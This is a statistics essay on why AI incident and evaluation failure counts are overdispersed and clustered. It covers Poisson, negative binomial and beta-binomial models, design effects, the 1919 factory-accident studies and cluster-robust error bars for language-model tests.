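# Overdispersion and clustering in AI incident counts

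## Incident rates and the assumption that incidents are independent

Overdispersion is variation in counts beyond what a statistical model predicts. Counts of AI incidents often show it because the incidents come in groups. One user, one badly written prompt or one faulty piece of connecting software can produce dozens. The usual formulas for the uncertainty of a failure rate assume that incidents are independent. When incidents come in groups, those formulas give margins of error that are too narrow, and a developer or regulator who relies on them will be too sure of the rate. Statisticians encountered the same problem with factory accidents in 1919.

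An incident is one recorded event that meets a stated definition of failure or harm, so the number of incidents depends on how the definition is worded. *Name it to tame it*, a proposal from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" that leads to injury or another listed harm, so several weeks of related failures may count as one incident. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), records a malware campaign once, however many victims it has. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), a paper on modelling the costs of AI subscriptions, notes that a single session with the coding tool Claude Code can contain hundreds of tool calls, the requests a model sends to other software, so the same session could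 be counted as one event or several hundred.

### Exposure and rate

Exposure is the amount of use in which incidents could have occurred, such as the number of sessions, messages, runs or miles. The incident rate is the expected number of incidents per unit of exposure, and the simplest estimate is the incident count divided by the exposure. Twenty incidents give an estimated rate of 2 per 1,000 sessions if there were 10,000 sessions, but only 0.02 per 1,000 if there were a million, so estimating a rate requires the exposure as well as the count.

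Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, define exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur". They argue that a raw count combines how readily people report incidents, how widely people use the system, and how often a given amount of use ends in harm, so a change in any of these could explain why a count doubles in a year. Before counting, they propose writing out a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts and over what period. For example, they consider conversations in which US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and ask in how many of these per year an AI system encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. The denominator is that set of conversations. Dividing by all chatbot traffic would give a far smaller number that doesn't measure how often the AI responds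 harmfully to users seeking this support.

US crash reporting has the same gap. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the federal road-safety regulator collects reports of crashes involving automated vehicles without adjusting them for exposure, so a fleet that drives more miles has more chances to appear in the data. Similarly, a model with more users can have more failures without being less reliable. Lin, Guo and colleagues also argue that dividing by miles is not enough, because location, road type and operating conditions differ too. A mile in city traffic and a mile on an empty suburban street count equally in the denominator but may carry quite different risks.

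### The Poisson and binomial models

Even with the right denominator, an estimated rate contains chance error, and it takes a probability model to say how much. For counts the standard choice is the Poisson model. If the rate is λ and the exposure is E, the expected count is μ = λE, and the probability of exactly x incidents is

P(x) = e^(−μ) μ^x / x!

The mean and variance of this distribution are both μ, so an analyst can estimate the uncertainty from the count alone. With 20 incidents, the standard deviation is about √20, or 4.5, and the exact 95% interval for the expected count is 12.2 to 30.9. If those incidents occurred in 10,000 sessions, the interval for the rate is 1.2 to 3.1 incidents per 1,000 sessions.

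The binomial model covers yes-or-no trials. If each of n sessions fails independently with probability p, the number of failures has mean np and variance np(1 − p). When failures are rare, 1 − p is close to 1 and the binomial and Poisson models are nearly the same. With an expected 20 failures in 10,000 sessions, the binomial variance is 19.96 and the Poisson variance is 20.

Both models assume that every session carries the same risk, whoever starts it (a common rate), and that one incident leaves the chance of the next unchanged (independence). *Comparison of statistical methods for the analysis of recurrent adverse events*, a study of repeated side effects in patients, treats independence as a real restriction, since counting models suit events such as a mild headache, which may not alter what happens to the patient afterwards. *A new regression model for overdispersed binomial data* lists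 the binomial's assumptions as a constant probability and independent trials, and reports that count data are overdispersed almost every time researchers apply binomial regression to them. Ignoring overdispersion can make standard errors seriously too small.

AI use breaks both assumptions. Someone who asks a chatbot about obscure tax law is more likely to get a false answer than someone who asks for recipes, so there is no common rate. The incidents are also not independent, because a user who discovers a wording that defeats the chatbot's safeguards will probably use it again.

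### Two records with the same total

Suppose a product has 500 users who each open 20 sessions in a month, and the month's log contains 20 incidents. Whether 20 users had one incident each or two users had ten each, the incident rate is 2 per 1,000 sessions and the Poisson interval is the same.

The two logs support very different forecasts for the next user to sign up. If 20 of 500 users had one incident each, a new user has about a 4% chance of at least one incident in a month (95% interval 2.5% to 6.1%), and will most likely have only one if any occur. If two of the 500 users had all 20 incidents, the chance is about 0.4% (95% interval 0.05% to 1.4%), but a new user who resembles those two would have around ten. The expected number of incidents per user is 0.04 in both cases, but the estimate is less certain in the second because it depends on only two people. Removing one of them would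 halve the total, whereas removing one of the 20 affected users in the first log would reduce it by 5%.

The variance-to-mean ratio, which is the variance of the counts divided by their mean, measures overdispersion. It equals 1 under a Poisson model when every unit has the same exposure and the same rate, and a ratio clearly above 1 indicates overdispersion. Across the 500 users, the log with 20 affected users has a mean of 0.04 and a variance of 0.038, a ratio of about 1. The log with two affected users has the same mean but a variance of 0.40, a ratio of about 10. The margin of error grows with the square root of the ratio, so the estimate of 0.04 incidents per user has a margin of about ±0.017 in the 20-user log and ±0.055 in the two-user log. The second margin includes negative rates, which are impossible, a sign that two affected users are too few for such a simple formula.

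Published variance-to-mean ratios for AI data vary widely. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) counted self-driving incidents by the month they happened and found a mean of 0.62 and a variance of 0.75, a ratio of 1.2. More than half of the months had no incidents, and no month had more than four. A negative binomial model, which allows each unit its own Poisson rate, fitted hardly better than a Poisson model. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* puts the variance of usage events on AI subscriptions at 3 to 20 times the mean. These events measure use rather than failures, but heavy users have more opportunities to run into failures.

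Unequal exposure pushes the variance-to-mean ratio above 1 even if every session carries the same risk. If half the users in a group have an expected count of 0.1 incidents, because they rarely log in, and the other half have an expected count of 1.9, the mean is 1 and the variance is 1.81. The excess variance comes entirely from the difference in use. A fair comparison sets each user's count against the number expected from that user's own exposure.

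### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

A cluster is a group of observations that share a user, integration, prompt, run or cause, and so tend to fail together. The intraclass correlation ρ measures this tendency as the correlation between two outcomes from the same cluster. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients* defines it as ρ = b/(b + w), where b is the variance between clusters and w is the variance within them. When ρ = 0, knowing that one of a user's sessions failed doesn't help predict that user's other sessions, and when ρ = 1, either all of a user's sessions fail or none do.

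The cost of this correlation follows from a short calculation. Let there be K clusters with m sessions each, and score each session 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. Every session has failure probability p and variance σ² = p(1 − p), and two sessions in the same cluster have covariance ρσ². The variance of a cluster's total is the sum of its m variances and its m(m − 1) covariances:

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

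The clusters are independent of each other, so the variance of the grand total is K times this. Dividing by (Km)² gives the variance of the estimated failure rate:

(σ²/Km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The term before the bracket is the variance for Km independent sessions. The bracket is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies that variance. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, traces it to the statistician Leslie Kish, who used it in 1965 for surveys that sampled people by neighbourhood. *Beta‐binomial model for meta‐analysis of odds ratios* gives the same bracket in the variance of the beta-binomial model, in which each cluster draws its own failure probability, and notes that any sum of yes-or-no trials with equal pairwise correlation has this variance. For rare failures, the design effect nearly equals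 the variance-to-mean ratio of the cluster totals. The log with two affected users had a ratio of 10 with 20 sessions per user, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.47, though two users are too few for a reliable estimate.

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give the same precision, and it equals the number of observations divided by the design effect. For 500 users with 20 sessions each and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 10,000 sessions give the same precision as about 1,490 independent ones. Intervals widen by a factor of √6.7, or about 2.6. If 2% of the sessions failed, the binomial interval would be 1.7% to 2.3%, and the corrected interval would be 1.3% to 2.7%.

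The same 10,000 sessions are worth more or less depending on how many users they come from:

| Users | Sessions per user | Design effect at ρ = 0.3 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 10,000 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 2.2 | 4,545 |
| 500 | 20 | 6.7 | 1,493 |
| 100 | 100 | 30.7 | 326 |

Collecting more sessions from the same users soon adds little information. With 500 users and a within-user correlation of ρ = 0.3, the effective sample size cannot exceed 500/0.3, or about 1,667, no matter how many sessions are logged. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the extreme case for test questions, where a cluster of perfectly correlated questions acts as a single observation.

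A ρ of 0.3 is close to what one study measured, though it may look high. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) sent 120 prompts to four models five times each and recorded whether each answer named an individual estate agent, car dealer or insurance broker. Żatuchin works for Rankfor.AI, an AI visibility company, and being named is hardly an incident, but many safety tests use the same layout. The intraclass correlation within prompts was 0.258 and the design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers gave as much information as 407 independent ones. On nine pairs of translated prompts, the models named someone in 36.7% of answers in English and 15.6% in the local language. Even this gap was not significant at the usual 0.05 level after correcting for clustering (p = 0.074).

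Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula a first-order heuristic, and prefers to model the clusters directly. Clustering raises the chance of seeing no failures at all, so a result of zero failures needs particular care. If 2% of users always trigger a failure and the rest never do, a test of 50 users with 20 sessions each has a 36% chance of finding no failures. With 1,000 independent sessions at the same 2% rate, the chance would be about two in a billion.

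Having few clusters is a further problem because the data then contain little information about how much clusters differ. In simulations with 20 people and about 30 texts from each, Anglin found that nominal 95% intervals based on the effective sample size contained the true value 93.0% of the time. Also using a t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of people, raised coverage to 94.7%. Anglin also asks whether the estimate will be applied to people outside the sample. Clustering matters less to a company that wants to know only how its present 500 users fared than to one forecasting for the next 500.

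### Why one observation per user cannot show unequal risk

In the first row of the table the design effect is 1, although ρ is still 0.3 and the users still differ. This looks odd at first. Suppose half of all users have no risk of failure and the other half have a 4% risk, and the analyst sees one session from each. A randomly chosen user fails with probability 2%, so the outcomes are ones and zeros with mean 0.02 and variance 0.02 × 0.98, exactly as if everybody had a 2% risk. In general, if user i has probability pᵢ and the average is p, the variance of a single outcome is

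E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] + Var(pᵢ) = p(1 − p)

whatever the spread of the pᵢ. The extra variance between users exactly offsets the reduced variance within them. Only a second session from the same user can reveal the difference, because users who failed once then fail again more often than the average would predict.

*Modeling overdispersed longitudinal binary data* shows how grouping repeated measurements can reveal overdispersion. In a study that measured infants repeatedly, the data treated as separate yes-or-no results had a mean of 0.150 and a variance of 0.128, as the formula p(1 − p) requires. Grouped by infant, the same data had a variance of 2.107, too large for the binomial model. In a second survey, with only two measurements per person, the grouped variance still looked ordinary. Clustering can add little variance with so few measurements, because the design effect cannot exceed 2.

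A single monthly incident count per user can reveal overdispersion across users, because each user could have an incident on many occasions during the month.

### Users, integrations and prompts

AI incidents cluster by user when one person finds a phrasing that gets a chatbot to ignore its rules and uses it every evening. They can also cluster by integration, which is a deployment where an outside product calls the AI system through its own software and prompts. For example, a travel agency's software might drop the year from every date, causing the model to give many customers the wrong cancellation terms. Each customer may have only one bad session, in which case a check for repeat users would find nothing.

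Incidents cluster by prompt especially in tests. Kaur describes Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts drew a response that evaluators judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and for one of the four prompts, about half of the sampled responses were bad. The card gives the number of prompts that drew a bad response but not the number of bad responses among the 1,640, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate per response, which is what matters to users.

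These levels overlap, and correcting for one can leave a larger problem at another. Suppose the 10,000 sessions from 500 users came through five integrations, with 2,000 sessions each. A correlation of just 0.01 between sessions in the same integration gives a design effect of 1 + 1,999 × 0.01, or about 21, and an effective sample size of 476, a greater loss than from a correlation of 0.3 within users. Hierarchical models can represent such differences by giving each deployment its own rate and treating those rates as draws from a common distribution, but the log has to record which integration each session came through.

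## Factory accidents in 1919 and the negative binomial model

During the First World War, the British government set up the Industrial Fatigue Research Board because it was concerned about the number of deaths and injuries in its war factories. In one of the Board's reports, *The incidence of industrial accidents upon individuals*, Greenwood and Woods (1919) examined how accidents were distributed among workers. Greenwood and Yule (1920) then worked out the statistical theory in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, to find out whether workers with several accidents were just unlucky or ran a higher risk than their workmates.

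Greenwood and Yule compared three explanations for the accident counts. Under pure chance, every worker has the same risk and an accident doesn't change it, so the counts follow a Poisson distribution. Under what later writers called contagion, workers start out equal but each accident changes the risk of the next, perhaps raising it by shaking the worker's nerve or lowering it by making her more cautious. Under unequal liability, workers differ from the start and each worker's risk stays constant. They thought contagion and unequal liability probably operated together in real life.

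The contagion model was hard to fit. Its general formula needs a separate rate for people with no accidents, one, two and so on. Applied to cancer deaths in 2,865 houses, it gave rates of 0.13 for houses with no death so far, 0.16 after one death, 0.95 after two and 0.61 after three. The last two rates had probable errors of 0.26 and 0.42 (a probable error is about two-thirds of a standard error), too large to show how the risk changed. A simpler version, with one rate before the first accident and another afterwards, fitted data from a shrapnel shop poorly. It predicted 260 workers with exactly one accident, but there were 294.

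### The counts for 647 shell workers

Unequal liability was much easier to fit, since it needed only the mean and variance of the counts. The best-known example covers women who made 6-inch high-explosive shells for five weeks, from 13 February to 20 March 1918 according to Haight (2001), in *Accident Proneness*, a history of the idea. The heading of the original table gives 648 women, but its rows add up to 647. The predictions are the ones Greenwood and Yule printed:

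| Accidents | Women observed | Poisson prediction | Negative binomial prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 406 | 442 |
| 1 | 132 | 189 | 140 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 or more | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |

If the two women in the last row had five accidents each, there were 301 accidents in total, with a mean of 0.465 per woman and a variance of 0.692. The variance-to-mean ratio is 1.49. The Poisson model predicts too few women with no accidents and too few with three or more (about 8, compared with the actual 26).

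The negative binomial model does better, but it still underestimates the number of women with exactly three accidents. By Karl Pearson's goodness-of-fit test, chance would produce a mismatch at least this large 29% of the time if the model were right. The figures for two groups of machinists were 64% and 18%, and the average over 14 data sets from the 1919 report was 38%. Greenwood and Yule warned that such figures should be treated with some caution when the model's parameters are estimated from the same data.

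### Deriving the negative binomial

Let λ be a woman's expected number of accidents in the five weeks. Given λ, her count x is Poisson:

P(x | λ) = e^(−λ) λ^x / x!

The value of λ differs from woman to woman. Suppose that it follows a gamma distribution, a skewed curve over the positive numbers, with mean μ and shape parameter k:

f(λ) = (k/μ)^k λ^(k−1) e^(−kλ/μ) / Γ(k)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, with Γ(n) = (n − 1)! for positive whole numbers. Greenwood and Yule first tried a normal curve for λ, but they expected liabilities to start at zero and extend to high values, which calls for a skewed curve. They chose the gamma distribution because it made the algebra easy, and said that no objective evidence favoured it over other skewed curves.

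To find the probability that a random woman has x accidents, average the Poisson probability over all values of λ:

P(x) = (k/μ)^k / (x! Γ(k)) × ∫ λ^(x+k−1) e^(−λ(1 + k/μ)) dλ

The integral runs from zero to infinity and equals Γ(x + k) / (1 + k/μ)^(x+k). Putting this in and collecting the powers gives the negative binomial distribution:

P(x) = [Γ(x + k) / (x! Γ(k))] × (k/(k + μ))^k × (μ/(k + μ))^x

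Settanni (2024), in *Counting on count regression*, gives the same formula with α in place of k, and notes that other authors use the reciprocal, 1/k, and call it the dispersion parameter. A reader who sees a published "dispersion" of 2 needs to know which convention it follows, because a larger value means more overdispersion under one and less under the other.

The variance has two parts. Each woman's own count varies around her λ with variance λ, which averages μ over all women. The λs themselves vary between women, and the variance of this gamma distribution is μ²/k. Adding the two gives

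variance = E[λ] + Var(λ) = μ + μ²/k

The excess over the Poisson variance grows with the square of the mean, whereas a quasi-Poisson analysis multiplies the Poisson variance by a constant factor φ. Rearranging gives an estimate of k:

k = mean² / (variance − mean) = 0.2164 / 0.2267 = 0.95

For the shell workers, differences in liability contribute 0.227 of the total variance of 0.692, or about a third. The rest comes from chance and would remain even if a manager knew every woman's λ exactly.

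### What k measures

A small k means that a few units carry most of the risk. Under the gamma distribution, k alone fixes the share of expected incidents that comes from the riskiest units:

| k | Share from the riskiest 10% | Share from the riskiest 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 65% |
| 0.95 (shell workers) | 34% | 53% |
| 10 | 16% | 30% |
| Infinite (Poisson) | 10% | 20% |

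Two groups with nearly the same mean can have quite different values of k. One of Greenwood and Yule's groups, 414 machinists, averaged 0.483 accidents per person over three months, close to the shell workers' 0.465. But the variance was 1.01, which gives a k of 0.44, so the risk was more concentrated than among the shell workers.

If liabilities are stable, k is the same for any observation period, but the variance-to-mean ratio, 1 + μ/k, rises with the length of the period because μ does. For the shell workers, the ratio would be about 1.1 over a week and about 6 over a year. A short record can therefore look almost Poisson even when the differences between people are large.

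### Other explanations that give the same counts

The good fit seemed to favour unequal liability, but contagion can produce exactly the same distribution. The mathematician George Pólya described such a model in 1930, and Haight credits Irwin with a proof in 1941 that contagion leads to the negative binomial. In Pólya's model everyone starts with the same rate. At time t, measured here in five-week periods, a person who has had n accidents has the rate

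(k + n) / (k/μ + t)

Each accident raises a worker's accident rate, and time without accidents lowers it as she gains experience. With the shell workers' values of k and μ, every woman starts with a rate of 0.465. After five weeks, the rate is 0.31 for a woman who has had no accidents and 1.30 for a woman who has had three.

The same formula gives a supervisor's forecast for women whose liabilities are unequal but constant. A woman with three accidents probably had a high λ all along, so the supervisor should raise her forecast to 1.30 even though nothing about her has changed. Because the two models give the same forecast at every moment, they assign the same probability to every possible record of accidents, including the exact times, and more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

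Neyman (1979), in *Some Memorable Incidents in Probabilistic/Statistical Studies*, recalls that he met this problem in the early 1950s while studying accidents to London bus drivers. He had expected the two models to predict very different distributions, so that he could use the drivers' records to tell which was right. He lists the episode under "non-identifiability", which means that different mechanisms predict the same data.

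Accidents may also come in spells. A machine might go out of adjustment for a morning and injure its operator twice. If the number of spells per worker follows a Poisson distribution and the number of accidents per spell follows a logarithmic distribution, the totals are again negative binomial. An average of about 0.38 spells per woman and 1.23 accidents per spell would reproduce the shell workers' fitted counts even if every woman had the same risk. *Accident Proneness* (Kemp and Kemp, 2005), an encyclopedia entry, reviews five competing models and concludes that attempts to identify the right one have been largely ineffective.

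### What a second period can settle

A second period can rule out some of these explanations. Rockhold and Kilpatrick, in *Methods of Discrimination Among Stochastic Models of the Negative Binomial Distribution*, use counts from two periods and the waiting times between events to distinguish unequal liability, spells and linear contagion. In linear contagion each accident adds a fixed amount to the rate and experience takes nothing off. All four models below fit the shell workers' first five weeks equally well, but they give different forecasts for the next five:

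| Explanation | Average per woman | Woman with no accidents so far | Woman with three so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal liability | 0.47 | 0.31 | 1.30 |
| Pólya's contagion | 0.47 | 0.31 | 1.30 |
| Linear contagion | 0.69 | 0.47 | 1.93 |
| Spells | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Linear contagion would make the whole factory's accident rate rise by about half. If accidents came in short spells, a woman's past record would not predict her later accidents, and her accidents would cluster in time. Only unequal liability and Pólya's contagion would remain indistinguishable, and separating them requires evidence from outside the accident record, such as a test given before anyone has had an accident.

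Bates and Neyman (1952), in *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness*, extended the unequal-liability model to pairs of counts for the same person. The model fitted the records of 166 London bus drivers well, whether Bates and Neyman compared the first four years with the fifth or the first year with the last four. The drivers' differences therefore appeared to persist, although Pólya's contagion would also explain this. The model did worse on office and industrial workers' absences through illness and injury, and failed in every comparison involving the largest group, 1,272 industrial workers. They suspected that a small subgroup with a different accident mechanism had caused the poor fit.

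They also showed that, under the negative binomial model, the forecast for the second period rises in a straight line with the first count. For the shell workers and a second period of the same length, the line is

expected accidents = μ(k + n) / (k + μ) = 0.31 + 0.33n

A woman who had three accidents should expect 1.30 in the next five weeks, because part of her record was bad luck. Statisticians call this adjustment towards the average "shrinkage". It means a factory would gain much less by dismissing workers with bad records than those records suggest. The 68 women with two or more accidents were 10.5% of the workforce and had 169 of the 301 accidents, or 56%. If unequal liability is the right explanation, they would have about 77 accidents in the next five weeks, roughly a quarter of the total.

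### The dispute over accident proneness

In the 1920s and 1930s, psychologists came to interpret λ as a personal trait called accident proneness and looked for tests to measure it. Haight describes some thirty years of this work, which produced no test that predicted individuals' accidents well. A 1929 study used thirteen tests of coordination and similar abilities, but even a weighted combination of them captured only part of whatever caused accidents. The idea still appealed to officials, because removing a few bad drivers would be cheaper than making roads safer. A 1938 report to the US Congress described a small group of drivers as definitely accident prone.

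Much of the popular evidence was that a small percentage of people had a large percentage of the accidents. Haight calls this a fallacy and repeats an example from a 1956 paper by Moore. Britain had about 6 million licensed drivers in 1952, and at most 200,000 of them had an injury accident, so about 3% of drivers had all of that year's injury accidents. In an average hour only 25 drivers had one, so a far smaller percentage had all of that hour's injury accidents. The concentration depends on the length of the period and is little evidence of whether the same drivers will crash again.

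Chance alone doesn't explain the repeated accidents among the shell workers, 26 of whom had three or more when the Poisson model predicts 8. The US Federal Railroad Administration's guide *Errors, Accidents, and Causation* (2011) dismisses accident proneness as a debunked theory and explains repeated accidents by random variation. It gives the example of 100 accidents falling by chance on 200 workers, leaving 121 with none. On the same assumption, about 18 workers (9%) would have two or more accidents each, together accounting for 39% of the total. The example is a fair warning against reading much into a few bad records.

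Stronger criticism came from studies that followed the same people over time. Haight reports that Adelstein (1952) analysed 1,452 accidents to men who shunted wagons on the South African railways. Chance was enough to explain the accidents in the first five years. Records of 122 men observed for eleven years gave better evidence that the men differed, but the correlations between periods were small, and men with the most accidents in their first year did not have significantly more over the next three. Adelstein concluded that proneness probably had little practical importance.

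A small correlation between accident counts in two periods is weaker evidence against lasting differences between workers than it seems. When the periods are of equal length, Bates and Neyman's formula for this correlation reduces to 1 − mean/variance. For the shell workers this is only 0.33, even though the model assumes that each woman's liability, λ, is perfectly stable. No predictor, not even λ itself, could have a correlation above 0.57 with the next period's counts, and the limit would be lower if accidents were rarer. In *Bus accident record: The return of accident proneness*, af Wahlberg and Dorn (2009) examined whether bus drivers' liability is stable over time and judged the conclusions of earlier investigations deficient.

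Haight guesses that proneness exists but that nobody can measure it, perhaps because clumsy people learn to compensate. Stable differences between workers could also exist without such a trait. A woman's λ depends on her machine, shift and hours as well as her habits, and a transfer to a safer machine might lower it at once. Venezian raises this problem for drivers in *The Distribution of Automobile Accidents* and tries to estimate how much of the variation in accident rates comes from unequal exposure. I think the evidence for lasting differences in liability is fair, and much stronger than the case for an accident-prone personality.

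### Forecasts for a risky user and a shared fault

The same question arises when one user of an AI system has many incidents. Suppose that 1,000 users average 0.1 incidents each per week, that k is 0.1, and that one user had six incidents last week. If users differ in lasting ways, for example because some keep asking for dangerous instructions, the forecast for that user next week is 0.1 × 6.1/0.2, or about 3, so suspending the account would prevent about three incidents a week.

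If a faulty software update instead caused all six incidents and the developer has since fixed it, the forecast falls back to 0.1 and suspending the user would achieve almost nothing. If the fault remains, the forecast should rise for everyone whose sessions pass through that software, including users with no incidents. If the cause is contagion, because the user keeps repeating a wording that defeats the safeguards, blocking that wording would do more good than blocking the user.

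The explanations also imply different margins of error for the weekly total. Suppose these 1,000 users have averaged 100 incidents a week over a long period. If the users have stable but unequal rates, next week's total has a standard deviation of 10, as in a Poisson model, because the same risky users are present every week. For 1,000 new users from the same population, the standard deviation would be 14, because the number of risky users among them is unknown. If the incidents come from an average of five faults a week, each producing 20 incidents across many users, the standard deviation is about 45.

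A developer usually has better evidence than a factory inspector had in 1918. Six failures with the same error message within ten minutes of an update suggest a shared fault, while six spread over a week and several software versions suggest that the user is the cause. The developer can also repair the suspected fault or block the wording and see whether the incidents stop. Researchers could not run such an experiment with the records of London's bus drivers.

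## Language-model tests that repeat the same prompts

A tester can send a language model the same prompt fifty times, and the answers will vary because the model generates its words partly at random. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes such a test as two-level sampling, in which the tester draws a task from a population of tasks and then makes several attempts at it. The results have the same structure as the factory records, with prompts in place of shell workers, though a factory could not put one worker through the same five weeks repeatedly.

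Repeated prompts can also show whether failures cluster because risks differ or because one failure makes another more likely, which accident records could not. If every sample starts a new session, the model has no access to its earlier answers, so one failure cannot affect the next. When one prompt fails 30 times out of 50 and most others never fail, the prompts must therefore differ in risk, unless an outside fault spoiled several samples at once. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) runs each task five times and guards against such faults by discarding runs that ended because credit ran out or the agent's test computer stopped working.

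### The beta-binomial model

Let θ be the failure probability of one prompt. The beta-binomial model assumes that θ varies between prompts according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with parameters a and b and mean p = a/(a + b). Given θ, the number of failures Y in n samples is binomial. Averaging over θ gives

P(Y = y) = [n! / (y! (n − y)!)] × B(y + a, n − y + b) / B(a, b)

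where B is the beta function. The negative binomial model does the same for Poisson counts, with a gamma distribution in place of the beta.

If v is the variance of θ, the intraclass correlation between samples of one prompt is ρ = v / [p(1 − p)]. The variance of Y then has the same form as for sessions from one user:

Var(Y) = n·p(1 − p)·[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The bracketed term is the design effect. For a beta distribution with parameters a and b, ρ = 1/(a + b + 1), so small values of a and b mean strong clustering.

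Suppose that a model fails 2% of the time on average and that ρ is 0.25, close to the 0.258 that Żatuchin measured for repeated prompts. A tester who can afford 5,000 samples could write 5,000 prompts or sample 100 prompts 50 times each:

| | 5,000 prompts, one sample each | 100 prompts, 50 samples each |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 100 | 100 |
| Design effect | 1 | 13.25 |
| Effective sample size | 5,000 | 377 |
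| Standard error (percentage points) | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 95% interval if 2% of samples fail | 1.6% to 2.4% | 0.6% to 3.4% |

If a tester samples each of 100 prompts 50 times, about 83 prompts would have no failures and the other 17 would have about six each. If every prompt had the same 2% risk, about 64 would fail at least once. A failure rate estimated from 100 prompts is uncertain because it depends on which risky prompts the tester includes. Under this model, about one prompt in 200 fails more than half the time. These prompts account for roughly 14% of all failures, but a set of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of containing at least one.

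Like one session per user, the first design cannot provide an estimate of ρ. Sampling 2,500 prompts twice each would provide one, and the effective sample size would still be 4,000.

### Cluster-robust standard errors

Evan Miller of Anthropic made the first prominent statement of this problem for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. It recommends cluster-robust standard errors, a method from the social sciences that does not require a beta distribution or equal cluster sizes. Let s_ic be the score on answer i in cluster c, s̄ the average score and N the total number of answers. If SE is the ordinary standard error, the clustered one is

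SE_clustered = √[SE² + (1/N²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)]

The triple sum runs over every pair of answers in the same cluster. A pair increases the variance when both scores are above average or both are below it, and reduces the variance when one is above and the other below. If answers in the same cluster are unrelated, these contributions roughly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

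For example, suppose a test samples ten prompts five times each. One prompt fails four times, another fails once and the rest never fail, so the failure rate is 5/50, or 10%. The ordinary standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/50), or 4.2 percentage points. The average is 0.5 failures per prompt, so the deviations from it are 3.5 for the first prompt, 0.5 for the second and −0.5 for each of the other eight. Their squares add up to 14.5, so the clustered standard error is √14.5/50, or 7.6 points.

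Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three published tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM translates each maths question into several languages. The last column below divides the number of questions by the square of the ratio between the two errors:

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Ratio | Effective sample size |
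|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |

RACE-H has about a third as many questions as DROP but gives nearly three times as much information about the average score, because its clusters are smaller and answers about the same passage are less alike. Software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) now corrects for clustering automatically.

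Giving two models the same prompts, rather than separate sets, makes the difference between their scores less uncertain, because a hard prompt tends to lower both. The standard error of the difference still needs to be clustered, because one model may have an advantage on all the questions about a passage.

### When repeated samples help

Repeats add information when the set of prompts is fixed, but with diminishing returns. With K samples per prompt, the variance of the estimated rate is ρ + (1 − ρ)/K times its value with one sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives an example in which success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which implies a ρ of 1/3. In that case, two samples per prompt reduce the variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Doubling the number of prompts would also halve the variance, using half as many answers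 as four samples per prompt.

New prompts can cost far more than samples, which favors drawing more samples from each prompt. If writing and checking a prompt costs as much as c samples, the variance for a given budget is lowest with about √[c(1 − ρ)/ρ] samples per prompt. At ρ = 0.25, the best number is about eight when a prompt costs as much as 20 samples. Fifty samples per prompt would be optimal only if a prompt cost as much as about 830 samples.

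Miller advises against trying to make results more repeatable by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Suppose that a model's success rates on true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it either always passes or always fails each question. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and ρ rises from 1/3 to 1, so fifty samples of a question contain no more information than one.

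Repeats are more useful for comparing versions of an AI agent, because an agent's results can vary a lot between runs. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that about 54% of the variance in agents' scores came from run-to-run noise rather than from how the agent was configured, so one run per configuration is a poor basis for choosing between them. A high ρ can help a developer find out which tasks an agent fails, because repeated runs of the same task tend to agree. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* therefore treats the between-task share of the variance as signal. However, a high ρ also widens the interval around an average failure rate estimated from a few tasks.

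### Why normal approximations fail in small tests

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. In the ten-prompt example, the clustered interval runs from −5% to 25%, even though a failure rate cannot be negative. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal curve. Ten prompts are too few for that approximation.

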